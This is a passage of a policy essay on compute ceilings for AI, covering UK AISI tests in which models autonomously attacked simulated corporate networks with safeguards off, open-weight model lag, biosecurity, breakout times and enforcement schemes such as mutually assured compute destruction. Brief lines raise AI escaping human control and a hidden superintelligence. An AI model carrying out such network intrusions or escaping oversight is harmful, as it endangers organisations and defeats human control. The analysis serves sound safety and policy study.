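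In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reported. A month later a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts, and in three of ten on a range no model had solved before, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

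The latest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. A model starts on a machine with network access but no login details and must take control of the company's research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be its fastest run.

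Several conditions made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an intrusion, and one of Windows' defences against password theft was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. But a human helper or a larger budget might have improved the results, which AISI considers a minimum estimate. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He also says the test does not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

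AISI measured only the attacking side. To learn who gains from parity, it would have to give a defender the same model and budget. The low cost could also help defenders, since the owner of a similar network could run the attack on it for about $168 and learn which route to close. But an intruder needs only one route, and the owner might have to repeat the search many times to find them all.

AI-assisted attackers have already targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post. The NCSC's advice suggests it sees repair as a weak point. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours and take old systems offline if they cannot repair or monitor them. He says none of this advice is new. Many organisations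 have evidently not followed it, and a better model alone won't give them the staff to do so.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, block dangerous requests or withdraw the model. A single release can therefore add far more potential attackers than another closed developer would.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each attempted five times. On these, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from the cyber ranges. On one of them, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as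 far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, but neither model completed the attack.

AISI trusts the comparison on ranges less, because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. If the same lag held for Mythos Preview, an open model with similar hacking skills would have followed between August and November 2026. But AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will reproduce that jump in skill. In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It was still far behind the leading American models at turning known browser flaws into working attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. However, it was better than GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping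 with attacks.

Open models can also be very cheap. A full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Claude run. The extra runs would help an attacker who could try thousands of poorly protected networks, but they would not help if the model always got stuck at the same step.

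Developers may stop publishing weights as their models become more dangerous. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* predicts that Chinese companies will do so fairly soon, because an open model with advanced hacking skills would threaten China as well. It cites a Reuters report that the Chinese government was considering restrictions. If developers could still build strong hacking models under a compute ceiling, banning the release of those models' weights would probably limit the number of attackers more than capping the number of developers would.

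### Why biology is different

In biology, having more model holders probably helps attackers more than defenders. One group that made and released a contagious pathogen might cause a pandemic, while another well-meaning laboratory with the same model would do little to speed up clinical trials or vaccine production. Biological defences can take years to develop, whereas a software company can sometimes release a fix within a day. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally quickly, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to their first authorisation, and much longer to distribute worldwide.

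Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their analysis of missiles may fit such attacks better than their cyber model does. Suppose a defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor works 70% of the time, and every missile that gets through hits its target. Ten missiles then produce three hits on average, and a hundred produce thirty. More investment by both sides keeps favouring the attacker because about 30% of the missiles still get through. The biological equivalent of closing that gap would be protecting nearly everyone against nearly any pathogen, for instance with clean indoor air and good masks.

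It is less clear how much AI helps biological attackers. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models exceeded its expert baseline on open-ended biology and chemistry questions by up to 60%, and were increasingly able to help people in real time during laboratory work. But a beginner with good answers may still be unable to carry out a delicate procedure.

A randomised laboratory trial tested this with 153 novices, some of whom had help from AI models available in mid-2025, and found no significant difference on its main outcome. This makes a very large effect less likely but doesn't rule out a moderate one. If 5% of novices could complete a difficult task without AI, a trial with two groups of about 76 people would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if AI raised the success rate to about 20%. It would usually miss a doubling to 10%, which could matter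 a great deal if many people attempted the task.

The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills that novices lack. Models have improved considerably since mid-2025, and no published trial appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. The result therefore cannot show that a compute ceiling near today's largest training runs would be safe.

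### The adaptation buffer

Society has some time to prepare between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its spread to almost anyone who wants it. Toner calls this time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She distinguishes controlling the most advanced models from keeping a fixed level of capability away from dangerous people. Governments can track the huge computing clusters that the most advanced models need. But once somebody has reached a given level of capability, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly, so governments would have to monitor ever smaller computers. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land had enough in the soil.

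Toner would therefore use controls mainly to gain time. Companies could keep new models private for a while, and researchers could forecast dangerous skills earlier to start preparing sooner. Meanwhile, governments could help power and water companies rework their security, and get the newest models into widely used defensive software before attackers have anything as good. For biology, she suggests screening synthetic DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring diseases more widely, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She offers these as illustrations because she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biology.

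Preparation matters more when there are many developers. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling which systems people build, and who gets them, becomes less feasible as more developers reach an advanced level. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. Adaptation is therefore especially relevant to convergence, which increases the spread even if nobody breaks the rules.

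A compute ceiling would do fairly little to lengthen the buffer for a skill that already exists. Followers might have less to copy from the leaders, but they would still be allowed to reach the skill, and better methods would keep reducing the compute it requires. Sixteen of the chips described earlier can perform about 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP in 100 days. If a dangerous skill first requires 10^26 FLOP and methods become three times as efficient each year, that cluster could train a model with the skill after about 6.8 years. If efficiency instead grows 16-fold a year, the faster rate in some estimates, it could do so after 2.7 years. Theft or publication of the weights would end the buffer immediately.

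A ceiling could, however, lengthen the time between new dangers. Suppose each new level of hacking skill spreads six months after it first appears, and defenders need twelve months to adapt to it. Each level then leaves society exposed for six months. If a new level appears every six months, society is always exposed. If a ceiling slows this to one every two years, society is exposed a quarter of the time. A fixed capability limit would reduce exposure further, because once defenders had adapted to the last level, no new one would appear while the limit held.

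Defenders would lose their head start in return. Once everyone reaches the same level, defenders have to rely on their other advantages, such as larger numbers, more money and access to their own source code. A big software company has all of these and might lose little, while a small hospital might lose a lot. A lower ceiling for followers would preserve the defenders' head start and lengthen the buffer, but it would also concentrate power among the leaders.

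The height of the ceiling matters most in biology. If permitted models can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and other developers catch up in one or two years, defenders will have too little time for work that takes many years. Even slow convergence would bring many developers to a dangerous level before society was ready. In cyber security, a year might be enough to protect most large organisations. Toner warns that very fast AI progress could defeat her strategy, and that the strategy does not address the danger of AI systems escaping human control.

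### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin's idea of defensive acceleration is to speed up technologies, such as secure software, vaccines and clean indoor air, that protect people more than they help attackers. He would rather spread this work among many independent groups than entrust it to a central authority. The idea suits a world with many near-frontier developers because it doesn't depend on keeping any developer behind the others.

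A ceiling could also free resources for this work. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call for speeding up technologies that help society withstand and recover from disruption by AI. If governments need to pace AI, the paper proposes encouraging companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety and to wider use of existing models. Companies could, for instance, use some of the spare computing power to look for flaws in widely used software. Transformer reports that the US government has already launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house for finding and repairing flaws in government systems and critical infrastructure.

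*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* objects that no technology is inherently offensive or defensive, and that peace depends more on statecraft than on invention. Jervis explains, for example, that mutual deterrence requires both sides to remain vulnerable, so a country that could shield its cities with missile defence might attack without fear of retaliation. AI agreements could have the same problem. Plan A ultimately relies on the threat to destroy chips, and a country would weaken that threat if it protected its data centres from sabotage.

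This objection is strong against defences that would protect one great power from another's retaliation, but much weaker against defences aimed at criminals or terrorists, whom retaliation may not deter anyway. The critique itself makes a partial exception for biotechnology. Governments could reduce the remaining risk by sharing the defences. If the United States and China had the same vaccines and software patches, neither could use them as a shield while attacking the other.

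### Evidence that defence was ahead

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe success in cyber security as defenders finding a large majority of the flaws in their systems, faster than new flaws appear. AISI could test part of this by giving an attacker and a defender the same model and equal budgets on one network, then doubling both budgets. If the attacker succeeded less often after the increase, the added investment would have favoured defence, at least on that network.

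Data from real organisations would be more persuasive. The most useful measure might be how long it takes to patch nearly all affected machines after a flaw is discovered, compared with how long it takes someone to first exploit it. If patches usually came first, even at small companies and hospitals, defenders would clearly be ahead. It would also be good evidence if damage from attacks fell while attackers' models improved, provided organisations were not hiding their losses.

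The standard should be higher in biology, where one failure may be catastrophic. DNA suppliers would have to catch nearly all of the disguised orders that testers sent them, and health services would have to show in exercises that they could detect an unfamiliar pathogen and protect most people before it spread widely. Trials with current models would also have to rule out moderate help to attackers. A trial would need about 870 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in novices' success rate from 5% to 10%, nearly six times as many as the trial with mid-2025 models had.

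## How fast a developer at the ceiling could break out, and who would stop it

A compute ceiling restrains a developer only while the developer would lose more than it gained by training above it. Breaking the rule gains little if others can notice a forbidden run and stop it before it ends, but if the run ends first, the developer has the stronger model and the others must deal with the consequences. The length of the run therefore matters a great deal to everyone in this dispute.

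### The breakout arithmetic

The time a training run takes is

days = FLOP needed ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × 86,400).

A developer with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that, can perform 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^27 in about 290. A developer with a million chips can perform 10^27 FLOP in about 29 days. If the ceiling is 10^26 FLOP, that developer could train a model with ten times the permitted compute in about a month.

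Breakout time also includes the work before and after the run, such as linking the chips, refining the model and testing what it can do. Very large runs also waste some capacity because chips sit idle while waiting for results from one another. But a developer could do much of the preparation lawfully, because a permitted run could use the same data and code. Outsiders may therefore have little more time to react than the run itself takes.

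Ten times the compute may not be decisive. The Institute for Progress equates a fourfold increase in compute with 6.5 months of progress at past rates, so a tenfold increase would be worth about 11 months. That would be a large lead in business, but it might give no decisive advantage between nuclear-armed states if James Fearon is right, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, that they would remain vulnerable to one another. A hundredfold increase would be worth about 22 months and would take the developer with a million chips about 290 days.

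### Equal models and unequal chips

Suppose two developers have each trained a model with 10^26 FLOP. Their models score the same on every test, but one developer has a million chips and the other has 200,000. The first would need 29 days for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, and the second would need 145.

If the smaller developer breaks out and the larger one notices after 30 days, the larger one can start its own run and finish on day 59, almost three months ahead. If the larger one breaks out and the smaller one notices after only ten days, the smaller one finishes on day 155, four months behind. The threat to match a breakout therefore restrains the developer with fewer chips but hardly affects the one with more. Developers can be equal at the ceiling and still differ greatly in how fast they could exceed it. Abecassis and colleagues estimated that the ratio of American to Chinese compute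 is also roughly five to one.

Stocks of chips are also growing quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters this year, or 2% of the country's output. Suppose a developer starts with 100,000 chips, its computing power quadruples every year, and better methods triple every year what a given amount of compute can do.

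| Years under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP | Time for a run of 10^27 FLOP | Time to train a model that needed 10^27 FLOP at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 290 days | 290 days |
| 1 | 72 days | 24 days |
| 2 | 18 days | 2 days |
| 3 | 4.5 days | The ceiling permits it |

The middle column is the better guide to a developer's lead over rivals, because rivals at the ceiling also use the improved methods. The last column shows how soon someone could reach a fixed level of danger. Chip stocks might grow more slowly under a ceiling, since companies would buy fewer chips for training. But customers would still want AI services, and the chips that run those services can usually also train models.

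### An agreement with a clock

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long two countries could sustain a pause while their stocks of chips grow. In this scenario, both stop making their models more capable but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. Those ideas run out as the follower approaches the paused leader, so a follower that cheats from the first day needs 12 months to catch up.

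Gan assumes compute doubles every six months and research speed grows with the square root of compute. A follower that starts cheating after one year of the pause then needs 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. The difference between the two countries' models is the same in both cases, so it is a poor measure of how long the leader has to respond.

In Gan's main example, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, an unanswered breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it resumes its own research and an open race follows. A country is therefore no better off cheating when the chance of timely discovery is at least (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. As the time to catch up shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep the chance that high, which costs more. Neither country will spend more on inspection than the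 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race. At the costs Gan assumes, inspection exceeds that limit in month 18.9.

The agreement can last until month 31.8 if inspection costs half as much, but it can't begin if inspection costs twice as much. Either a two-month delay in restarting research or compute that doubles every three months brings the end date forward to month 10.9.

In the model, parity in compute makes a follower harder to deter. A follower six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much compute as the leader. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much inspection, which is more than either country would accept in the main example. When the countries are equal in both compute and capability, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once. Whether an agreement can start, and how long it can last, then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six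 months of progress is enough, no agreement can start. If it takes 12 months, the agreement can last until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8. Anything that makes a small lead less useful, such as good defences, therefore helps to sustain parity.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides some of them, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the dates. The standard of deterrence is also low, because it requires only that cheating be unprofitable on average. A 32% chance of discovery achieves that, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that chance to 10% would take about three and a half times as much inspection as either country would buy, even at the start.

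The threatened response to cheating in the model may also not be credible. When Gan uses the AI Futures Project's much higher risks, under which a race from the start would end in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leader prefers to keep waiting even after it catches the follower cheating. Its threat to resume becomes credible only once safety research has made a race more survivable. The agreement therefore works only between months 6.1 and 10.4, whereas Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years.

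However, if both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, restraint becomes more valuable and the date in the main example moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5. In this model, a follower that overtook a paused leader would also still lose the longer race, because the leader has much greater research capacity. The follower's breakout is decisive only if it can use its temporary lead before the leader recovers.

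### How enforcement wears away

In Gan's analysis, inspection becomes more expensive but always remains possible. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers how governments could lose the ability to inspect. He assumes that they have adopted a treaty like MIRI's draft and that today's models are safe enough for people to keep running. He lists 15 ways such a treaty could become difficult or impossible to enforce, and rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse.

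The nearly irreversible changes are better methods, a new approach to AI that needs far less compute, and the training, release or independent spread of a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments can't make researchers forget a discovery, though they can, at least in principle, recover smuggled chips.

Training is much easier to police than use. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy of a model is gone. Enforcers therefore need to stop a forbidden run before it finishes. After that, closing the developer's data centre would not be enough, because inspectors would have to watch every small cluster that might hold a copy.

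Convergence could make several of these problems worse. Monitors care about the number of chips they have lost track of, which can rise even while the share stays small. If 1% of ten million chips are missing, someone could in theory gather all 100,000 and complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. If the stock grows to 100 million and 1% are still missing, the missing million could complete 10^27 FLOP in the same time. If more countries develop AI, more governments also have to agree to inspection.

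Barnett would restrict how many chips small buyers can purchase directly and let them rent computing power remotely, which would allow followers to grow without spreading chips around the world. He would also keep chip manufacturing concentrated. These measures suit either a halt or a ceiling with many developers, but they fit less well with middle powers' wish for independence.

He recommends acting early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. This is a sensible reason to count chips and develop monitoring, which cost fairly little and keep other choices open, but a weaker reason to impose a strict ceiling now, since the point could be many years away.

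### Small violations at low levels

A stricter ceiling can increase the advantage gained by cheating. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that small violations matter more when weapons are few. If two states have 1,000 missiles each and one hides another 20, it gains a 2% advantage. If they have ten each, hiding another 20 gives the cheater three times as many as its rival.

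Plan A applies similar reasoning to AI. It argues that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little while many rivals were near the frontier and had huge data centres, but might gain a lot if governments had dismantled the chip industry. In that case, by 2040 the project might have improved its methods ten- to a hundredfold and be only a few years from automating AI research, with no rival able to match it.

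Their own figures make the first half of the claim plausible. They model a hidden project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Open developers would have 200 million at the start of 2029 and use about half for AI research, so the project would have one two-hundredth of their research compute. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Parrack's figures imply, the project would move at about 7% of the speed the open developers could reach. Over a five-year halt, it would make about as much progress as they could make in four months at full speed. That gain is modest if progress is steady, but dangerous if AI has begun to accelerate its own development.

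However, the rivals' chips don't slow the hidden project. Developers at a ceiling aren't advancing, and having many of them helps only after someone has discovered the project and let them respond. Some readers of the plan also argue that a full shutdown would be safer in one respect, because a hidden superintelligence in a world without advanced robots would have to build its own industry, which other countries would notice and could bomb. Under Plan A, much of that industry would already exist.

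Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a further danger of large compute stocks. Plan A pauses software progress but lets compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040. A defector could also use all the methods that researchers had published but governments had banned.

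Small chip stocks therefore favour a small hidden project, while large ones favour an open breakout by a major developer. Freezing stocks near their present size might avoid the worst of both, since lawful developers would have far more compute than a hidden cluster and new chips would stop shortening breakout times. Forethought leans towards starting this way, with a ban on new data centres and chip factories while software advances slowly. Governments could add chips later much more easily than they could destroy them. But better software, unlike chips, leaks to hidden projects, and a large model that reasons in readable text may be safer than a smaller, more efficient one that doesn't. Forethought is unsure whether advancing through software or through more chips is safer overall.

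### When the offender is a company

A company's own government has the first chance to stop it. If the forbidden run takes 290 days, a regulator can go to court. If it takes 29 days, the regulator needs an emergency order, and if it takes four days, inspectors need standing authority to shut down the data centre. Stopping the company is easier when the government has other equally good suppliers, but that helps little if the government itself ordered or chose to tolerate the breakout. Then only other states can respond, and they have two main ways to do it.

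### Sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that great powers already deter one another from seizing a decisive lead in AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that bids for dominance threatens its rivals, who would be at its mercy if it succeeded and could suffer along with everyone else if it lost control of its AI. Its rivals therefore have good reason to disable the project before it finishes, and a state that expects this has little reason to begin.

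Maginative's *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* describes how rivals could respond in stages, starting with intelligence gathering and escalating to covert interference with training, open cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, physical strikes on data centres. The target can back down at each stage. The threat works without a treaty as long as large AI projects are visible and fragile.

A rival needs time to escalate through the three kinds of attack. Suppose it takes two weeks to confirm what it is seeing, then gives each kind one week to work. The last attack would end after five weeks, too late to stop a 29-day run but months before a 290-day run would finish. Deterrence by sabotage is therefore strongest when breakout is slow, and growing stocks of chips weaken it by making breakout faster.

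Covert interference is also easy to misread, because a developer whose run fails for no obvious reason may blame its engineers and try again. An open strike is clear, but one on American or Chinese soil could start a war between nuclear powers, so the threat is least believable against the states most able to break out. Deterrence also fails if rivals don't know about the project, underestimate its importance or think they can win the race themselves.

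### Mutually assured compute destruction

*AI 2040* proposes that governments deliberately accept this vulnerability as part of the deal. In Forethought's explanation, the United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and its chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada and depend on messages from the United States. If either country detected a violation, it would stop the messages and destroy the other's data centres. The other would presumably do the same in return, and both would fall back on chips they had kept in storage since before the deal.

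This improves on sabotage in some ways. Both sides know in advance what they would attack, and the targets are outside the two countries' territory, which should lower the risk of nuclear war. A government can also reverse its decision to stop the messages if it has made a mistake.

The greatest difficulty is whether anyone would carry out the threat. Forethought points out that, as in nuclear deterrence, China would not destroy America's data centres after an American violation because it would lose its own in return. It could keep them by racing instead. Mutual destruction would also worsen China's relative position. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%, a ratio of less than two to one. The chips in storage are divided according to the shares from before the deal, 80% for the United States and 8% for China, so the ratio after mutual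 destruction would be ten to one.

A defector with intact chip factories and robots could rebuild quickly, so an effective response would have to destroy those as well as its data centres. By 2040, chip factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls, and expects far greater pressure against destruction on this scale.

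Barnett answers that leaders who feared AI enough to restrain their own developers would probably fear it enough to enforce the rule. This is reasonable for the leaders who sign the agreement, but Plan A would have to survive several changes of government. A later president who had never shared that fear would still be obliged to wreck the economy to enforce the rule.

Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also turn a false alarm into a catastrophe. Relying mainly on the reversible step, stopping the messages, seems better. A government could do that for a week, while it inspects, on evidence that would never justify a bombing. It would still need a physical threat in reserve, because a defector might already have disabled the mechanism that stops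 its chips.

### Deciding without a missile on the radar

Nuclear deterrence works partly because both sides know that radar can detect a missile launch. Critics of Plan A compare the AI equivalent of radar to a panel of experts who argue and then conclude that someone might have launched something. A prohibited training run can look much like a permitted one, and specialists may disagree about whether a new method is dangerous.

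Alarms from even fairly accurate monitors would often be false. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a breakout in any given year, and monitors raise the alarm in 90% of years with a breakout and 5% of years without one. An alarm would then have only a 27% chance of being correct. If a second, independent check with the same error rates confirms it, the chance rises to 87%, and a third raises it to 99%. But if each check takes ten days, a 29-day run will be over before the third is finished. A slower breakout leaves time for more checks, so enforcement would be more accurate as well as more likely to arrive in time.

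Defenders of deterrence can reply that arms control has rarely had a signal as clear as a missile launch. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, the US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The assessment distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation matters and having time for countermeasures. Governments managed all three without certainty, although a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance within a month.

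Negotiators could also make the signal clearer by treating any obstruction of inspectors as a violation in itself. It is much easier to establish whether inspectors can see into a data centre than whether a computation inside it is dangerous. Some obstructions would be accidents, such as power cuts, so the automatic response should stop the chips, not destroy them. With this change, the objection about warning signals is more a reason to design the agreement carefully than a reason to reject it.

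### A threat with other uses

A country that can cripple its rival's economy could use that power in a dispute over trade or territory. Critics of Plan A suggest that China might trigger mutual destruction if its economy depended less on AI than America's did. For instance, if an American economy of 100 lost half its output and a Chinese economy of 80 lost 30%, China's economy would then be the larger, at 56 to America's 50. China might also hesitate to sign because an unstable American president could trigger the destruction without good reason.

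The stored chips partly answer this, because after mutual destruction the United States would have ten times China's compute, and China would probably lose the recovery. But the United States would then have its own motive to misuse the threat, since its narrow lead in compute would become overwhelming. The temptation may therefore be mainly American, which is awkward for a plan that needs China's consent.

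Another reply is that nuclear powers have been able to ruin one another over any quarrel for decades and have never done it. This is somewhat reassuring, but bombing data centres in a thinly populated area would kill far fewer people than a nuclear attack, so leaders might be more willing to threaten it. Storing more chips would reduce the damage such an attack could do, though it would also leave a defector with more chips for its next attempt. This objection seems harder to answer than the one about warning signals.

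### Leaving enforcement to others

States that could stop a breakout may wait for one another to act, as they may with any other aggressor. Forethought considers a case in which Europe also reaches the frontier. Some of Europe's data centres would have to be within China's reach, so the United States would depend on China, its main rival, to destroy them. Europe and China could also break out together.

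The deal would also need the cooperation of governments other than the two that signed it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats third countries as peripheral. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the countries that would host the data centres all have their own interests, and he expects them to bargain over exemptions, security guarantees and access to technology.

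Naming the enforcers in advance would help, but the agreement also has to say how many of them must agree to act. Suppose three states can each help to disable a defector's chips. After a real violation, each independently has a 70% chance of favouring this. In any year without a violation, each has a 2% chance of mistakenly favouring it.

| Who must agree to stop the chips | Chance of action after a violation | Chance of a mistaken stop each year |
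|---|---|---|
| One named state | 70% | 2% |
| Any one of three | 97% | 6% |
| Any two of three | 78% | 0.1% |
| All three | 34% | Almost none |

Requiring two of the three states to agree looks best here. It makes action slightly more likely than relying on a single state, makes mistakes much rarer, and prevents any one country from using the threat in its own disputes. Two states could still conspire against the third. The 70% would also fall if each state expected the others to act, or if all three relied on the same doubtful intelligence. Dozens more developers would add few enforcers, since few states could disable a great power's chips.

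### Cruisers and centrifuges

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how states behave just below a ceiling. It gave each of five powers a total allowance for battleships, but it limited cruisers only by size, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each, and not by number. Many British cruisers of the time displaced only 4,000 to 5,000 tons, but the great navies soon began building ships of 10,000 tons, and the maximum became the standard. Talks about numbers failed in 1927. In 1930 the three largest navies finally agreed on totals for cruisers with 8-inch guns: 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan.

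Japan also prepared for breakout while staying within the rules. It armed its four Mogami-class cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, which kept them out of the restricted category, but designed them to take ten 8-inch guns later. It swapped the guns in 1939 and 1940, after leaving the treaty system. The largest breakout, the battleship Yamato, was much slower. It displaced more than 60,000 tons, against a limit of 35,000, and entered service in December 1941, five years after the treaty lapsed. The United States and Britain didn't know its true size, but they had time to suspect a violation and raise their own limit to 45,000 tons in 1938.

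The 2015 nuclear deal capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67% uranium-235, compared with about 90% for a weapon. But reaching 3.67% takes about two-thirds of the enrichment work needed for 90%, so the deal also limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms and cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100. American officials estimated that these limits together lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

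The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. Iran exceeded the deal's enrichment cap in July 2019. It reached 20% enrichment in January 2021 and 60% that April, by which point about 98% of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade was done. In early 2023 a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025, almost six years after Iran first exceeded the cap.

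A compute ceiling that limits only the size of a training run repeats the mistake of the cruiser rule, because it doesn't limit the number of chips. Iran's deal is the better model, since its negotiators chose a breakout time and calculated the permitted quantities from it. By the same method, for a run of 10^27 FLOP to take at least six months, a developer could have no more than about 160,000 of the chips described above available for training. The largest developers probably own far more than that already, so monitors would have to make sure the rest were used for other work.

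Iran breached its nuclear limits in steps, and for years no single step provoked a military attack. A developer that exceeded its ceiling by 20% and then by 50% might meet the same hesitation. Iran had still not built a bomb by June 2025, so fear of attack may have deterred the last step, though it did not deter the earlier ones. The states that bombed Iran did not have to fear nuclear retaliation from it, whereas anyone who attacked American or Chinese data centres would.
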